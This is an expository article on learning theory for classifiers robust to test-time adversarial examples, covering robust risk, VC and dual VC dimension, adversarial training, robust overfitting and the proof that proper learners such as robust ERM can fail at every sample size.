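# Minimax optimal learning of predictors robust to test-time adversarial examples

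## The learning problem and what minimax optimal means

Adversarially robust learning is the study of predictors that stay correct when someone tampers with their input. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when researchers found that very small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Much of the work since then has been practical, and stronger attacks broke many of the proposed defences. Theorists study how few training examples suffice to learn a robust predictor. A learning algorithm is minimax optimal if it needs no more than that minimum, up to a constant factor. Guarantees from 2018 cover only well-behaved cases, while proofs from August and September 2026 show that robust learning can be done with no more data than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

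Suppose a program reads medical scans and must answer +1 if a scan shows an abnormality and -1 if it does not. Each pixel is a number between 0 and 1, and an adversary can change each one by up to ρ = 0.01. A radiologist would probably notice nothing, but the adversary can choose among a vast number of slightly different scans and needs only one that the program mislabels. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use this pixel rule as their main illustration in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Tampering can also be physical, as with small stickers on a traffic sign that fool a self-driving car.

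All of this happens at test time, after training. The training examples are clean, independent random draws from the same source as the future examples. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, stresses that this is a different problem from learning on an adversarial training set, where an attacker corrupts the examples from which the program learns. Researchers study that problem under names such as malicious noise and data poisoning. In the test-time problem, the difficulty lies in the perturbations of examples that the learner has never seen.

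### Perturbation sets and robust risk

Let X be the set of all possible inputs. A predictor is a function h that labels each input +1 or -1. The perturbation set U assigns each input x a set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. In the scan example, U(x) is the set of all images whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels of x by at most ρ. U(x) must be nonempty, but the theory places almost no other restrictions on U, so U(x) need not be a ball around x or have any geometric shape.

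Examples are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and they come from an unknown probability distribution D. The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation that h mislabels:

R_U(h; D) = Pr over (x, y) from D of [ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error rate, so ordinary learning is a special case of robust learning.

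A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let inputs be real numbers, let the predictor h_t output +1 when x ≥ t and -1 otherwise, and let the adversary move any input by up to ρ. An input less than ρ away from t counts as a robust error whatever its label, because the adversary can push it to either side of the threshold. If an input has a 3% chance of being that close to t, the robust risk of h_t is at least 3%, even if h_t labels every unperturbed input correctly.

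The learner receives n examples and outputs a predictor, which is judged against a class H of predictors, such as all thresholds on the line or all neural networks of a fixed architecture. A distribution is robustly realizable if some predictor in H has zero robust risk on it, and a dataset is robustly realizable if some predictor in H makes no robust error on it. For thresholds, this means that a gap at least 2ρ wide separates the negative inputs from the positive ones. In the agnostic setting, which does not assume robust realizability, the learner tries to come within ε of the smallest robust risk of any predictor in H, which may be well above zero.

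The most direct way to learn is to pick a predictor from H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. This is robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM. In symbols, it chooses h in H to minimise

(1/n) × (number of i for which h(z) ≠ y_i for some z in U(x_i)).

On robustly realizable data the minimum is zero. Practitioners approximate robust ERM by adversarial training. They search for damaging perturbations of each training example and adjust the network until it labels those correctly too. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training as a heuristic version of robust ERM.

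Robust ERM is a proper learner, meaning its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output any predictor, and usually takes a majority vote of predictors in H. Suppose H consists of intervals on the line, each of which labels its own points +1 and all others -1. The majority vote of [0, 2], [1, 4] and [3, 5] is +1 on [1, 2] and [3, 4] but -1 between them, so it is not an interval. In ordinary learning, allowing improper predictors reduces the amount of data needed by at most a logarithmic factor. It matters far more in robust learning, because for some classes every proper learner fails.

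### VC dimension, its dual, and Sauer's lemma

How much data a class needs depends on how flexible it is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1, because a single point can get either label, but with two points a < b no threshold gives +1 to a and -1 to b. Intervals have d = 2, because two points can get all four labellings, but with three points any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

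Sauer's lemma turns this one number into a count. On any q points, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + ... + C(q, d)

different labellings, where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of q. For q ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (eq/d)^d. The point of the lemma is that the count grows like a power of q, while the number of conceivable labellings, 2^q, grows exponentially. With d = 2 and q = 10 the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, out of 1,024 conceivable labellings, and intervals produce exactly 56. Proofs in learning theory lean on this gap constantly. Note, though, that the lemma counts labels at finitely many fixed points, and U(x) will often contain infinitely many. Much of the trouble in robust learning starts there.

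The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of hypotheses and points. Given k predictors h_1, ..., h_k from H, each input x produces a pattern (h_1(x), ..., h_k(x)), and d* is the largest k for which some k predictors yield all 2^k patterns. For intervals, d* = 2, the same as d. The intervals [0, 2] and [1, 3] yield all four patterns, since the inputs 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 lie in the first only, in both, in the second only and in neither. Three intervals cannot yield all eight patterns. As x moves along the line, the pattern changes at most six times, and it is the same at the start and end because x is outside all three intervals, so there are at most six different patterns.

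The dual VC dimension d* can also be much larger than the VC dimension d. For example, three predictors can be defined on eight inputs so that each input gets a different pattern of three labels. All eight patterns then occur, so d* = 3. Shattering two inputs would take four predictors, so d = 1. The same construction with 2^(d+1) - 1 predictors gives a class with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension 2^(d+1) - 1.

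Assouad proved in 1983 that no class can exceed that value. Suppose that some 2^(d+1) predictors in H yielded every pattern. We can number them with the binary strings of length d + 1. For each position j, some input gets +1 from exactly those predictors whose string has a 1 at position j. These d + 1 inputs then receive every possible labelling, which contradicts the assumption that H has VC dimension d.

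For d = 10, the upper bound on d* is already 2,047. Many natural classes stay well below it. Montasser notes that d* = d for halfspaces and that d* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations. The dual dimension matters for robustness because a vote must be correct at every point of U(x), and d* controls how many randomly chosen voters are needed to approximate a large vote at every input simultaneously.

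### What ordinary learning costs

Ordinary learning theory provides the yardstick. Its standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner must reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 - δ over the draw of the training set, whatever the distribution is. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that makes this possible. It is finite for all ε and δ exactly when d is finite, and plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a predictor from H with the fewest training errors, is then always good enough. In the realizable case ERM needs at most on the order of

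(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples.

The lower bounds are almost the same. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a proof that uses a set of d + 1 points that the class shatters (so the class there has VC dimension d + 1). One point has probability 1 - 4ε, and the other d, the rare points, share the remaining 4ε equally. A rough count shows why this case is hard. Suppose the labels of the rare points are set by coin flips. To reach error ε, the learner has to label at least three quarters of the rare points correctly. It can only guess the labels of those it has not seen, and will get about half of them wrong, so it must have seen at least about half of the rare points. Since n examples contain about 4εn rare ones, n has to be at least about d/(8ε).

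The log(1/δ) term comes from a simpler argument. If two predictors disagree only in a region of probability ε, then n examples all miss that region with probability (1 - ε)^n, which stays above δ until n reaches roughly log(1/δ)/ε.

For decades a factor of log(1/ε) separated the upper and lower bounds. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap. His learner takes a majority vote over many predictors, each of which fits one of a family of heavily overlapping subsets of the training data, and it needs only on the order of

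(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. This learner is improper, and for some classes it has to be. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, review the later work: ERM and other proper learners cannot shed the logarithm in general, while several simpler voting schemes can. In the agnostic setting the logarithm disappears without any voting, and ERM itself reaches the optimal order, (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

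With d = 50, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the optimal realizable rate is about 5,700 examples, the ERM bound about 23,700, and the agnostic rate about 569,000. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra examples, because δ enters only through its logarithm. Dropping the realizability assumption increases the number of examples the most.

### Minimax risk

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defines the target for robust learning in stages. It first fixes one learner A, one distribution D and a sample size n. The training set S is random, so the robust risk of the output A(S) is random too, and the paper averages it over all training sets of size n.

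Next, keep the learner fixed and let the distribution be as bad as possible, within the limits of the realizable setting. This gives the worst-case expected robust risk of A:

E_n(A; H, U) = the largest value, over all robustly realizable D, of the expected R_U(A(S); D).

(Strictly speaking it is a supremum, since no single worst distribution need exist.) Finally, choose the best learner:

E_n(H, U) = the smallest value of E_n(A; H, U) over all learners A, proper or improper.

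The minimax risk E_n(H, U) is a minimum over learners of a maximum over distributions. The sample complexity at level ε is the smallest n for which E_n(H, U) ≤ ε. When a failure probability δ is also given, the robust risk must be at most ε with probability at least 1 - δ, as in PAC learning.

The learner is fixed before the distribution is chosen, so it must handle every distribution. The worst distribution may depend on the sample size n, so a learner can do well on each fixed distribution as n grows and still have a large worst-case risk at every n. This worst-case distribution is separate from the test-time adversary, who picks z from U(x) for each test example after training. The analysis considers the worst distribution because the learner doesn't know which distribution its data come from, and that distribution stays fixed throughout training and testing.

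### Optimal for a given pair, and optimal over all perturbation sets

A learner is optimal for a given pair (H, U) if its worst-case risk matches E_n(H, U) up to constants. It is optimal over all perturbation sets if it matches the best guarantee that depends only on the VC dimension of H and holds for every U. Because U(x) = {x} is a permitted perturbation set, a guarantee that holds for every U cannot be better than the ordinary rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. How close it could come to that rate was an open question for years.

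The two standards can differ greatly. Let X have 1,000 inputs and let H contain every possible predictor on them, so that d = 1,000. If U(x) = {x}, a learner needs on the order of 1,000/ε examples. If instead U(x) = X for every x, the adversary can replace any input with any other. A predictor with zero robust risk must then give the same label everywhere, and a robustly realizable distribution can contain only one label, which the learner can find from a single example. Montasser and colleagues present this case with an infinite X, where d is infinite and one example is still enough. They also present a more natural case, in which the predictors are halfspaces over infinitely many features and the adversary may alter all but k of the features arbitrarily. Here d is also infinite, but on the order of k examples suffice because the learner can discard the features that the adversary controls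 and learn a halfspace on the rest.

A bound that depends only on d does not reflect any of this. The learners behind such bounds sometimes do much better than their guarantees on easy pairs. With U(x) = X, for instance, robust ERM gets everything right after one example. But Montasser and colleagues constructed a class on which any learner that sees U only on its training examples can fail however large the sample, while a learner with full knowledge of U needs no examples. The 2026 voting learners for the realizable setting also see U only on their training examples, so although they are optimal over all perturbation sets, they can still use far more examples than necessary on a particular pair.

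A learner that is optimal for one pair may be useless for another. For example, the rule "give every input the label of the first training example" is perfect when U(x) = X but fails badly when U(x) = {x}. A learner that is optimal for every pair has expected risk within a constant of the best for each U, and therefore also for the worst U, so it meets both standards. But this does not determine how large that risk is. When the learner of 2022 achieved optimality for every pair, the best known bound in terms of d alone was still exponential in d, and a linear bound was only a conjecture.

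### The leave-one-out argument

The papers on optimal robust learners bound expected risk with an old leave-one-out argument. Given a dataset of n examples, the learner is trained n times, each time on all but one example, and tested on the one held out. Suppose the learner is symmetric, meaning that the order of the training examples does not affect its output. If it makes at most k errors in total across these n tests on every realizable dataset of size n, then its expected risk after training on n - 1 examples is at most k/n.

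The expected risk after n - 1 examples is the probability of an error on the last of n independent examples after training on the first n - 1. Because all n examples come from the same distribution, holding out the i-th example instead gives the same probability. The expected risk is therefore the average of these n probabilities, which is 1/n times the expected number of errors when each example is held out in turn. The number of errors never exceeds k, so the expected risk is at most k/n.

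The averaging step still works with an adversary, provided that we count errors on examples and not on perturbations. The test input is now a perturbation z of a fresh random draw x, chosen by an adversary who can see the predictor, so z is not interchangeable with the training inputs. Montasser and colleagues point out that this breaks the classical analysis of one well-known ordinary learner, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which builds its prediction around the test input itself. To count errors on examples, define the robust loss of a predictor f on an example (x, y) as 1 if f mislabels some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. This loss accounts for the adversary's choice but depends only on f and the clean pair (x, y). The clean pairs are still independent draws from one distribution, so they are interchangeable as before. A sample from a robustly realizable distribution is also robustly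 realizable with probability 1, so the bound k applies to it.

Thresholds illustrate the argument. Suppose the adversary can move inputs by up to ρ, and the learner places its threshold at the smallest positive training input minus ρ, or answers -1 everywhere if it has seen no positive example. Consider any robustly realizable dataset of n examples, with one held out. If the held-out example is negative, the learner classifies all of its perturbations correctly, because they lie below the smallest positive input minus ρ. A positive example causes an error only if it is the smallest one, since holding it out moves the threshold up and the adversary can then push the input below it. So k = 1, and after 99 examples the expected robust risk is at most 1/100, whatever the distribution and however large ρ is.

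For a general class, the hard part is finding a learner with a small k. In ordinary learning, the one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves k = d for every class, so its expected risk is at most d/n, with no logarithmic factor. In the robust problem, a held-out example counts as correct only if the prediction is right on all of U(x), and for robust ERM, k cannot be bounded in terms of d alone.

The argument also bounds only the average risk over training sets. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but the new bound has a factor of 1/δ, where the optimal rate has only log(1/δ). To remove that factor, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine predictors trained on initial segments of the data with many different lengths.

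## Robust empirical risk minimisation and its early guarantees (to 2018)

Robust ERM was nevertheless the standard approach before 2019, and theorists could prove that it works for some classes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) observe in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every earlier guarantee they knew of relied on uniform convergence, meaning that robust error on the training set is close to true robust risk for all predictors in H at once.

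### From robust ERM to adversarial training

Robust ERM is hard to carry out exactly. To count robust errors, one has to search all of U(x_i) for each training example. The count also changes in jumps as the predictor changes, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the count with a smooth loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights of a neural network and L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. On a training set, their problem is to choose θ to minimise

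(1/n) × the sum over i of [ the largest value of L(θ, z, y_i) over z in U(x_i) ].

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of this problem. For the inner maximum it uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point z_0 in U(x) and repeats the step

z_(t+1) = the point of U(x) closest to z_t + α × sign(gradient of L at z_t).

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the image back into U(x) if it has left. After several steps, the result is used as an approximation to the worst perturbation. The outer minimisation then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

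PGD can miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD 100,000 times on each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so the team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their best networks correctly labelled more than 89% of attacked images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

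The approximation is less reliable when the inner search uses little compute. Fast versions of adversarial training take only one gradient step per image, and the network sometimes learns to resist that single step while stronger attacks still fool it. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The collapse is a failure to solve the training problem, and more training examples would not obviously fix it.

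### Uniform convergence and the robust loss class

Even an exact solution to the training problem only guarantees correct labels around the training examples. Uniform convergence extends the guarantee to new ones. Write R(h) for the robust risk of h and R̂(h) for the fraction of training examples on which h makes a robust error. Suppose that R̂(h) and R(h) differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H. Let ĥ be the output of robust ERM and h* the best predictor in H. Then

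R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The outer inequalities use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the fewest robust errors on the training set. The convergence has to be uniform over H because ĥ depends on the data. The law of large numbers would be enough for a predictor fixed in advance, but robust ERM may select a predictor whose training error is misleadingly low.

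The argument is the same as in ordinary learning. What may change is the number of examples that uniform convergence takes. To find that number, treat the robust loss of each h in H as a function of the labelled example. These functions form the robust loss class. It shatters a set of labelled examples if, for every subset, some h in H makes robust errors on exactly that subset. Let v be its VC dimension. From Vapnik's general theory of learning, Montasser derives uniform convergence to within ε, with probability at least 1 - δ, from on the order of

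(v + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. The VC dimension of H itself does not appear in this bound.

In ordinary learning v = d, because once the correct labels are known, the errors of h determine its outputs and vice versa. With an adversary, a robust error on (x, +1) means only that h outputs -1 somewhere in U(x), and the same h may also make a robust error on (x, -1). In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) therefore define a corrupted version of h that outputs +1 at x if h is +1 on all of U(x), -1 if h is -1 on all of U(x), and otherwise a third symbol that counts as wrong whatever the label. The robust risk of h equals the ordinary risk of its corrupted version.

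For thresholds on the line, the corrupted h_t is always wrong at inputs less than ρ from t, and v = 1, the same as d. No two examples can produce all four error patterns. If both are positive, any threshold that is wrong on the larger input is also wrong on the smaller one, and the reverse holds if both are negative. With a positive example at a and a negative one at b, some threshold is right on both only if a - b > 2ρ, and some threshold is wrong on both only if a - b < 2ρ.

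### Halfspaces under bounded perturbations

A halfspace predictor extends the threshold to inputs with m features. It outputs the sign of a·x - b, where a is a list of m weights and b is a number. The class has VC dimension m + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that v is also m + 1 when the adversary may add any vector from a fixed set that is closed, bounded, convex and symmetric about the origin. This result covers the pixel rule and the other common norm balls.

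The proof is short, and the pixel rule shows how it goes. By changing each feature by up to ρ, the adversary can shift a·x by at most ρ(|a_1| + ... + |a_m|). Rescale a and b so that this quantity is 1. The halfspace is then robustly correct on (x_i, y_i) exactly when s_i = y_i(a·x_i - b) is greater than 1. The numbers s_1, ..., s_n depend linearly on the m + 1 parameters in a and b. If n > m + 1, there must therefore be coefficients w_1, ..., w_n, not all zero, such that

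w_1 s_1 + ... + w_n s_n = 0 for every halfspace.

We can assume that the coefficients sum to at least zero, flipping all their signs if necessary. Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct on exactly those examples with w_i > 0. Then each product w_i(s_i - 1) would be nonnegative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the sum equals -(w_1 + ... + w_n), which is at most zero. Hence no halfspace produces this error pattern, and the robust loss class cannot shatter more than m + 1 examples. It does shatter some sets of m + 1 examples if the inputs are far enough apart.

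Robust ERM learns halfspaces in the agnostic setting with the same order of examples as ordinary learning. With m = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound for coming close to the best halfspace is about 10,600 examples with or without the adversary. A stronger adversary can still increase the best halfspace's error, and more data cannot reduce that error.

The theorem also covers an adversary that can change inputs without limit in some directions, and each such direction lowers v by one. If the adversary can overwrite 95 of 100 features, v drops from 101 to 6. This result depends on the geometry, however, and Cullina and colleagues also built classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v.

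### At most k perturbations per input

Another way to bound v is to limit U(x) to at most k perturbations, as when an attacker has k fixed alterations to choose from. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour studied this case in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), first circulated in 2018. An earlier sample-size bound by other researchers applied to finite classes and grew as 1/ε⁴. Attias et al. reduced this growth to 1/ε² and extended the bound to infinite classes of finite VC dimension d, with a sample size that grows as kd, up to logarithmic factors.

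Their learner treats the problem as a game between a player who chooses predictors and a player who chooses perturbations. It needs only a routine for ordinary ERM, and it can output a predictor outside H. As Montasser and colleagues point out, the improper output is meant to make the computation easier. The statistical analysis still relies on uniform convergence, so it would apply to robust ERM too.

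A much smaller bound, with v of order d log k, follows from Sauer's lemma. Montasser credits this bound to Attias and colleagues and gives a proof by counting. Take n examples and list all their perturbations, which makes at most nk points. The labels that h gives to these points determine on which of the n examples it makes a robust error. There are therefore no more error patterns than labellings of the nk points, and Sauer's lemma limits those to (enk/d)^d. To shatter the n examples, the robust loss class needs all 2^n patterns, so

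2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d.

Because the right side is only a power of n, the inequality can hold only when n is at most of order d log k (for k ≥ 2). With d = 10 and k = 1,000, it fails for all n ≥ 154, so v is at most 153, compared with kd = 10,000. Increasing k to 1,000,000 increases the limit on v only to 260.

This result applies to digital images, but the bound is of little use for them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. An adversary who can change each number by up to 8 levels has up to 17 choices for each, so k can reach 17^3072. The base-2 logarithm of that is over 12,500, and the bound on v becomes thousands of times d. If U(x) is a ball in a continuous space, k is infinite and the counting argument gives no bound.

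### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Cullina and colleagues left the value of v for neural networks to later work, but experimenters can measure the gap for a particular network. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines this gap as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, by default under the same ten-step PGD attack. It was clear by 2019 that the gap could be large even when the gap in ordinary accuracy was small, and Montasser and colleagues gave this as a reason to doubt robust ERM.

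Rice, Wong and Kolter tracked the gap during training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10, robust test error dropped just after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose for the rest of training, even as the network fitted its training set better. They named this robust overfitting. The effect is relatively small in ordinary deep learning, but they also found it in robust training on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection).

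Early stopping improved the robustness of adversarial training. Against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, plain adversarial training with early stopping had a robust test error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43.4% previously reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method. Against an adversary who could move the whole image by a Euclidean distance of up to 128/255, early stopping lowered the error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

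Researchers now routinely guard against the problem. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for both the most robust epoch (one pass through the training data) and the last one. The network behind the 50.45% result for fast training was also chosen by checking robustness on validation data after every epoch.

Robust test accuracy remains well below ordinary test accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robustly trained models correctly labelled 82–94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but only 27–64% under attacks of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 16–54%. All these figures are for test images, so they do not measure how much robustness the models lose between training and test data.

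*Learning What Not to Learn* (August 2026) adapts models that match images to text, training them on some categories and holding out others. Averaged over 11 datasets, with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 27.48% on the training categories and 15.65% on the new ones. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 60.04% to 38.98%. Uniform convergence does not guarantee accuracy on new categories, since it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

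A large gap between training and test robust error is evidence against uniform convergence at the sample size in question, because uniform convergence must hold for every predictor in the class, including the trained network. The early-stopping result also shows that an approximate form of robust ERM can select a worse predictor than another in the same class. In the Euclidean case, the fully trained network had a robust test error 2.7 percentage points higher than that of an earlier version of itself.

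But this evidence concerns particular datasets at fixed sizes. It is compatible with a finite but very large v, in which case enough data would close the gap. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, robust test error fell as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and as the signal became stronger relative to the noise, though the attack was weak. The data may also be hard for every learner, as *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proved for a Gaussian model. VC bounds are also a poor guide to neural networks, since they usually far overestimate test error even without an adversary. Settling whether robust ERM can fail at every sample size while another learner succeeds requires a proof, because the question is about worst-case distributions.

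## Why robust ERM and regularisation can fail at every sample size (2019)

Montasser and colleagues gave such a proof in 2019 by constructing a class H of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it receives. For every proper learner and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which some predictor in H has zero robust risk, but the learner's output has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Robust ERM is a proper learner, so it also fails.

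In the theorem, each perturbation set U(x) is an ordinary ball containing every point within distance ρ of x. The learner may know H and U completely and compute for as long as it likes, but it does not know the distribution. The result has no counterpart in ordinary binary classification, where plain ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension.

### Predictors with private errors

Let x_1, ..., x_q be inputs whose perturbation sets U(x_i) do not overlap, all with correct label +1. For each subset B of these inputs, the class contains one predictor h_B, which outputs -1 at one point inside U(x_i) for each x_i in B and +1 everywhere else. No two predictors share any of these -1 points, and none of the points is an x_i.

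For example, if q = 2, ρ = 1, and the inputs are x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 10 on the line, the class has four predictors. One outputs +1 everywhere, one outputs -1 only at 0.5, one outputs -1 only at 10.5, and the last outputs -1 at both 0.7 and 10.7. All four label the unperturbed inputs correctly, but the adversary can make the last one misclassify either input by moving that input 0.7 to the right.

The predictor h_B makes a robust error on (x_i, +1) exactly when x_i is in B. Every subset B has its own predictor, so all 2^q error patterns occur. The robust loss class therefore shatters the q examples, and its VC dimension v is at least q.

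The VC dimension of the class itself stays at 1. No point gets -1 from more than one predictor in the class. To shatter two points z and z', the class would need two predictors that give -1 to z, one giving -1 to z' and the other giving +1, so it cannot shatter any pair.

A large v rules out fast uniform convergence, but this alone does not prove that proper learning fails. The class above contains the predictor that outputs +1 everywhere, which makes no robust errors. Robust ERM may miss it, because many other predictors also fit the training examples and err only on unseen inputs. A proper learner that breaks ties in favour of the predictor with the fewest -1 outputs would find it immediately. Montasser and colleagues therefore removed easy choices like this one from the class, so that every proper learner would fail.

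### Six inputs and two examples

With six inputs, restricting the class to predictors that err on exactly two of them leaves C(6, 2) = 15 predictors. Each is robustly correct on the other four inputs. The class no longer contains the predictor that outputs +1 everywhere.

Suppose the distribution is uniform on four of the six inputs and the label is always +1. For any choice of four, the predictor in the class whose errors lie on the other two inputs has zero robust risk. The learner sees n = 2 examples and must pick one of the 15 predictors.

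Suppose the distribution is uniform on x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4, and the learner has seen x_1 and x_2. Six predictors fit these examples, one for each pair of errors among x_3, x_4, x_5 and x_6. The predictor with errors on x_5 and x_6 has robust risk 0, the one with errors on x_3 and x_4 has robust risk 1/2, and the other four have robust risk 1/4. The learner cannot tell from the data which to choose, because the same data would be equally likely if the distribution were uniform on x_1, x_2, x_5 and x_6.

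This gives a bound for every proper learner. Choose the distribution at random from the 15 possibilities. After two distinct examples, the two other inputs that can occur are equally likely to be any two of the four unseen ones, so each unseen input can occur with probability 1/2. An error on an input that can occur adds 1/4 to the robust risk. If the learner's output errs on two unseen inputs, its expected robust risk is

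2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4.

Choosing a predictor that errs on a seen input only increases the risk, because that input can occur. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4, however the learner chooses its predictor.

With probability 1/4, the two draws are the same input, which leaves five inputs unseen. Each of these is in the distribution's support with probability 3/5, so the expected robust risk is at least 2 × 3/5 × 1/4 = 0.3. Combining the two cases gives an average of at least 0.2625 over the 15 distributions, so the learner's expected robust risk is at least 0.2625 on at least one of them.

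The problem is difficult because every predictor the learner may choose is vulnerable on two of the six inputs, so the learner has to guess which inputs will occur. The labels add no difficulty, since every example is positive.

### From two examples to any number

For a general sample size n, take 3n inputs, keep the predictors that err on exactly n of them, and let the distribution be uniform on 2n of them. If the sample contains s distinct inputs, each unseen input can occur with probability (2n - s)/(3n - s). This is at least 1/2, because s is at most n. Each error on an input that can occur now adds 1/(2n) to the robust risk, so the expected robust risk is at least

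n × 1/2 × 1/(2n) = 1/4.

The form with probabilities follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is at most 1 when this happens and at most 1/8 when it does not, so

1/4 ≤ p + (1 - p)/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7.

A learner with many more than n examples would succeed on this construction, because it would eventually see all 2n inputs that can occur and could then pick the perfect predictor. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined the constructions for all n into one class. Each n has a block X_n of 3n inputs with its own predictors H_n, and no two perturbation sets overlap, within a block or between blocks. The class H is the union of all the H_n.

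As defined so far, a predictor from another block outputs +1 on every perturbation of every input in X_n, so a proper learner could choose it and make no errors. To prevent this, each predictor in H_n is redefined to output -1 at the unperturbed inputs of all other blocks. A predictor from another block is then wrong on every example from X_n.

The adjustment does not raise the VC dimension. A private point still gets -1 from only one predictor, so it cannot be part of a shattered pair. Two inputs in the same block always get the same label, and two in different blocks never both get +1, because a predictor that gave both +1 would have to come from both blocks. Any other point gets +1 from every predictor. So d = 1, while v is infinite.

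For any proper learner and sample size n, the learner fails on some distribution on X_n. No finite number of examples is therefore enough for a proper learner to achieve even a robust risk of 1/8 on every distribution.

### Penalties and surrogate losses

A natural response to overfitting is regularisation, which adds a penalty ψ(h) for complicated predictors. Applied to robust ERM, it chooses h in H to minimise

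R̂(h) + ψ(h),

where R̂(h) is again the fraction of training examples on which h makes a robust error. Learning theorists call this structural risk minimisation. As Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, notes, rules of this form are proper, because the predictor they select still comes from H.

The proof above used no other fact about the learner, so it covers every penalty, including one tuned on held-out data, provided that the held-out examples count towards n. It also covers surrogate losses, such as the smooth loss in adversarial training, and random choices among the predictors that fit. It covers early stopping too, because a network stopped early has the same architecture as one trained to the end.

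In the six-input class, suppose the penalty is lowest for the predictor that errs on x_5 and x_6, and the learner picks the lowest-penalty predictor that fits the examples. If the distribution is uniform on the first four inputs, the learner has zero robust risk from the start. But if the distribution is uniform on x_3, x_4, x_5 and x_6, and the two examples are x_3 and x_4, the same predictor still fits and has robust risk 1/2. Changing the penalty changes which distributions are bad for the learner, but there are bad distributions for every penalty.

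Regularisation has a stronger justification in ordinary learning. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that a learner must trade some fit for simplicity to guarantee that its output is close to the best available and that its training error is a good estimate of its true error. The argument builds on the link between small VC dimension and uniform convergence, which does not hold here for robust error. H has VC dimension d = 1, which makes it about as simple as a class can be by that measure, yet its members' robust errors on the training set can be poor estimates of their robust risk at any sample size.

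Regularisation can still be useful in practice. Early stopping helped on CIFAR-10, and a penalty suited to the data may work well. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every class of finite VC dimension and every distribution.

### Three predictors can outvote each other's errors

An improper learner can classify all six inputs robustly by taking the majority vote of any three different predictors from the class. Each predictor alone is vulnerable on two of the inputs, but at most one of the three outputs -1 at any point, so the majority is +1 everywhere. The resulting predictor is the one that the construction removed from the class.

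In the joined class, three predictors from different blocks could all be wrong on the same unperturbed inputs. One training example from X_n prevents this, because every predictor from another block is wrong on it. Any three different predictors that fit the example therefore come from H_n, and their vote is right on the whole block.

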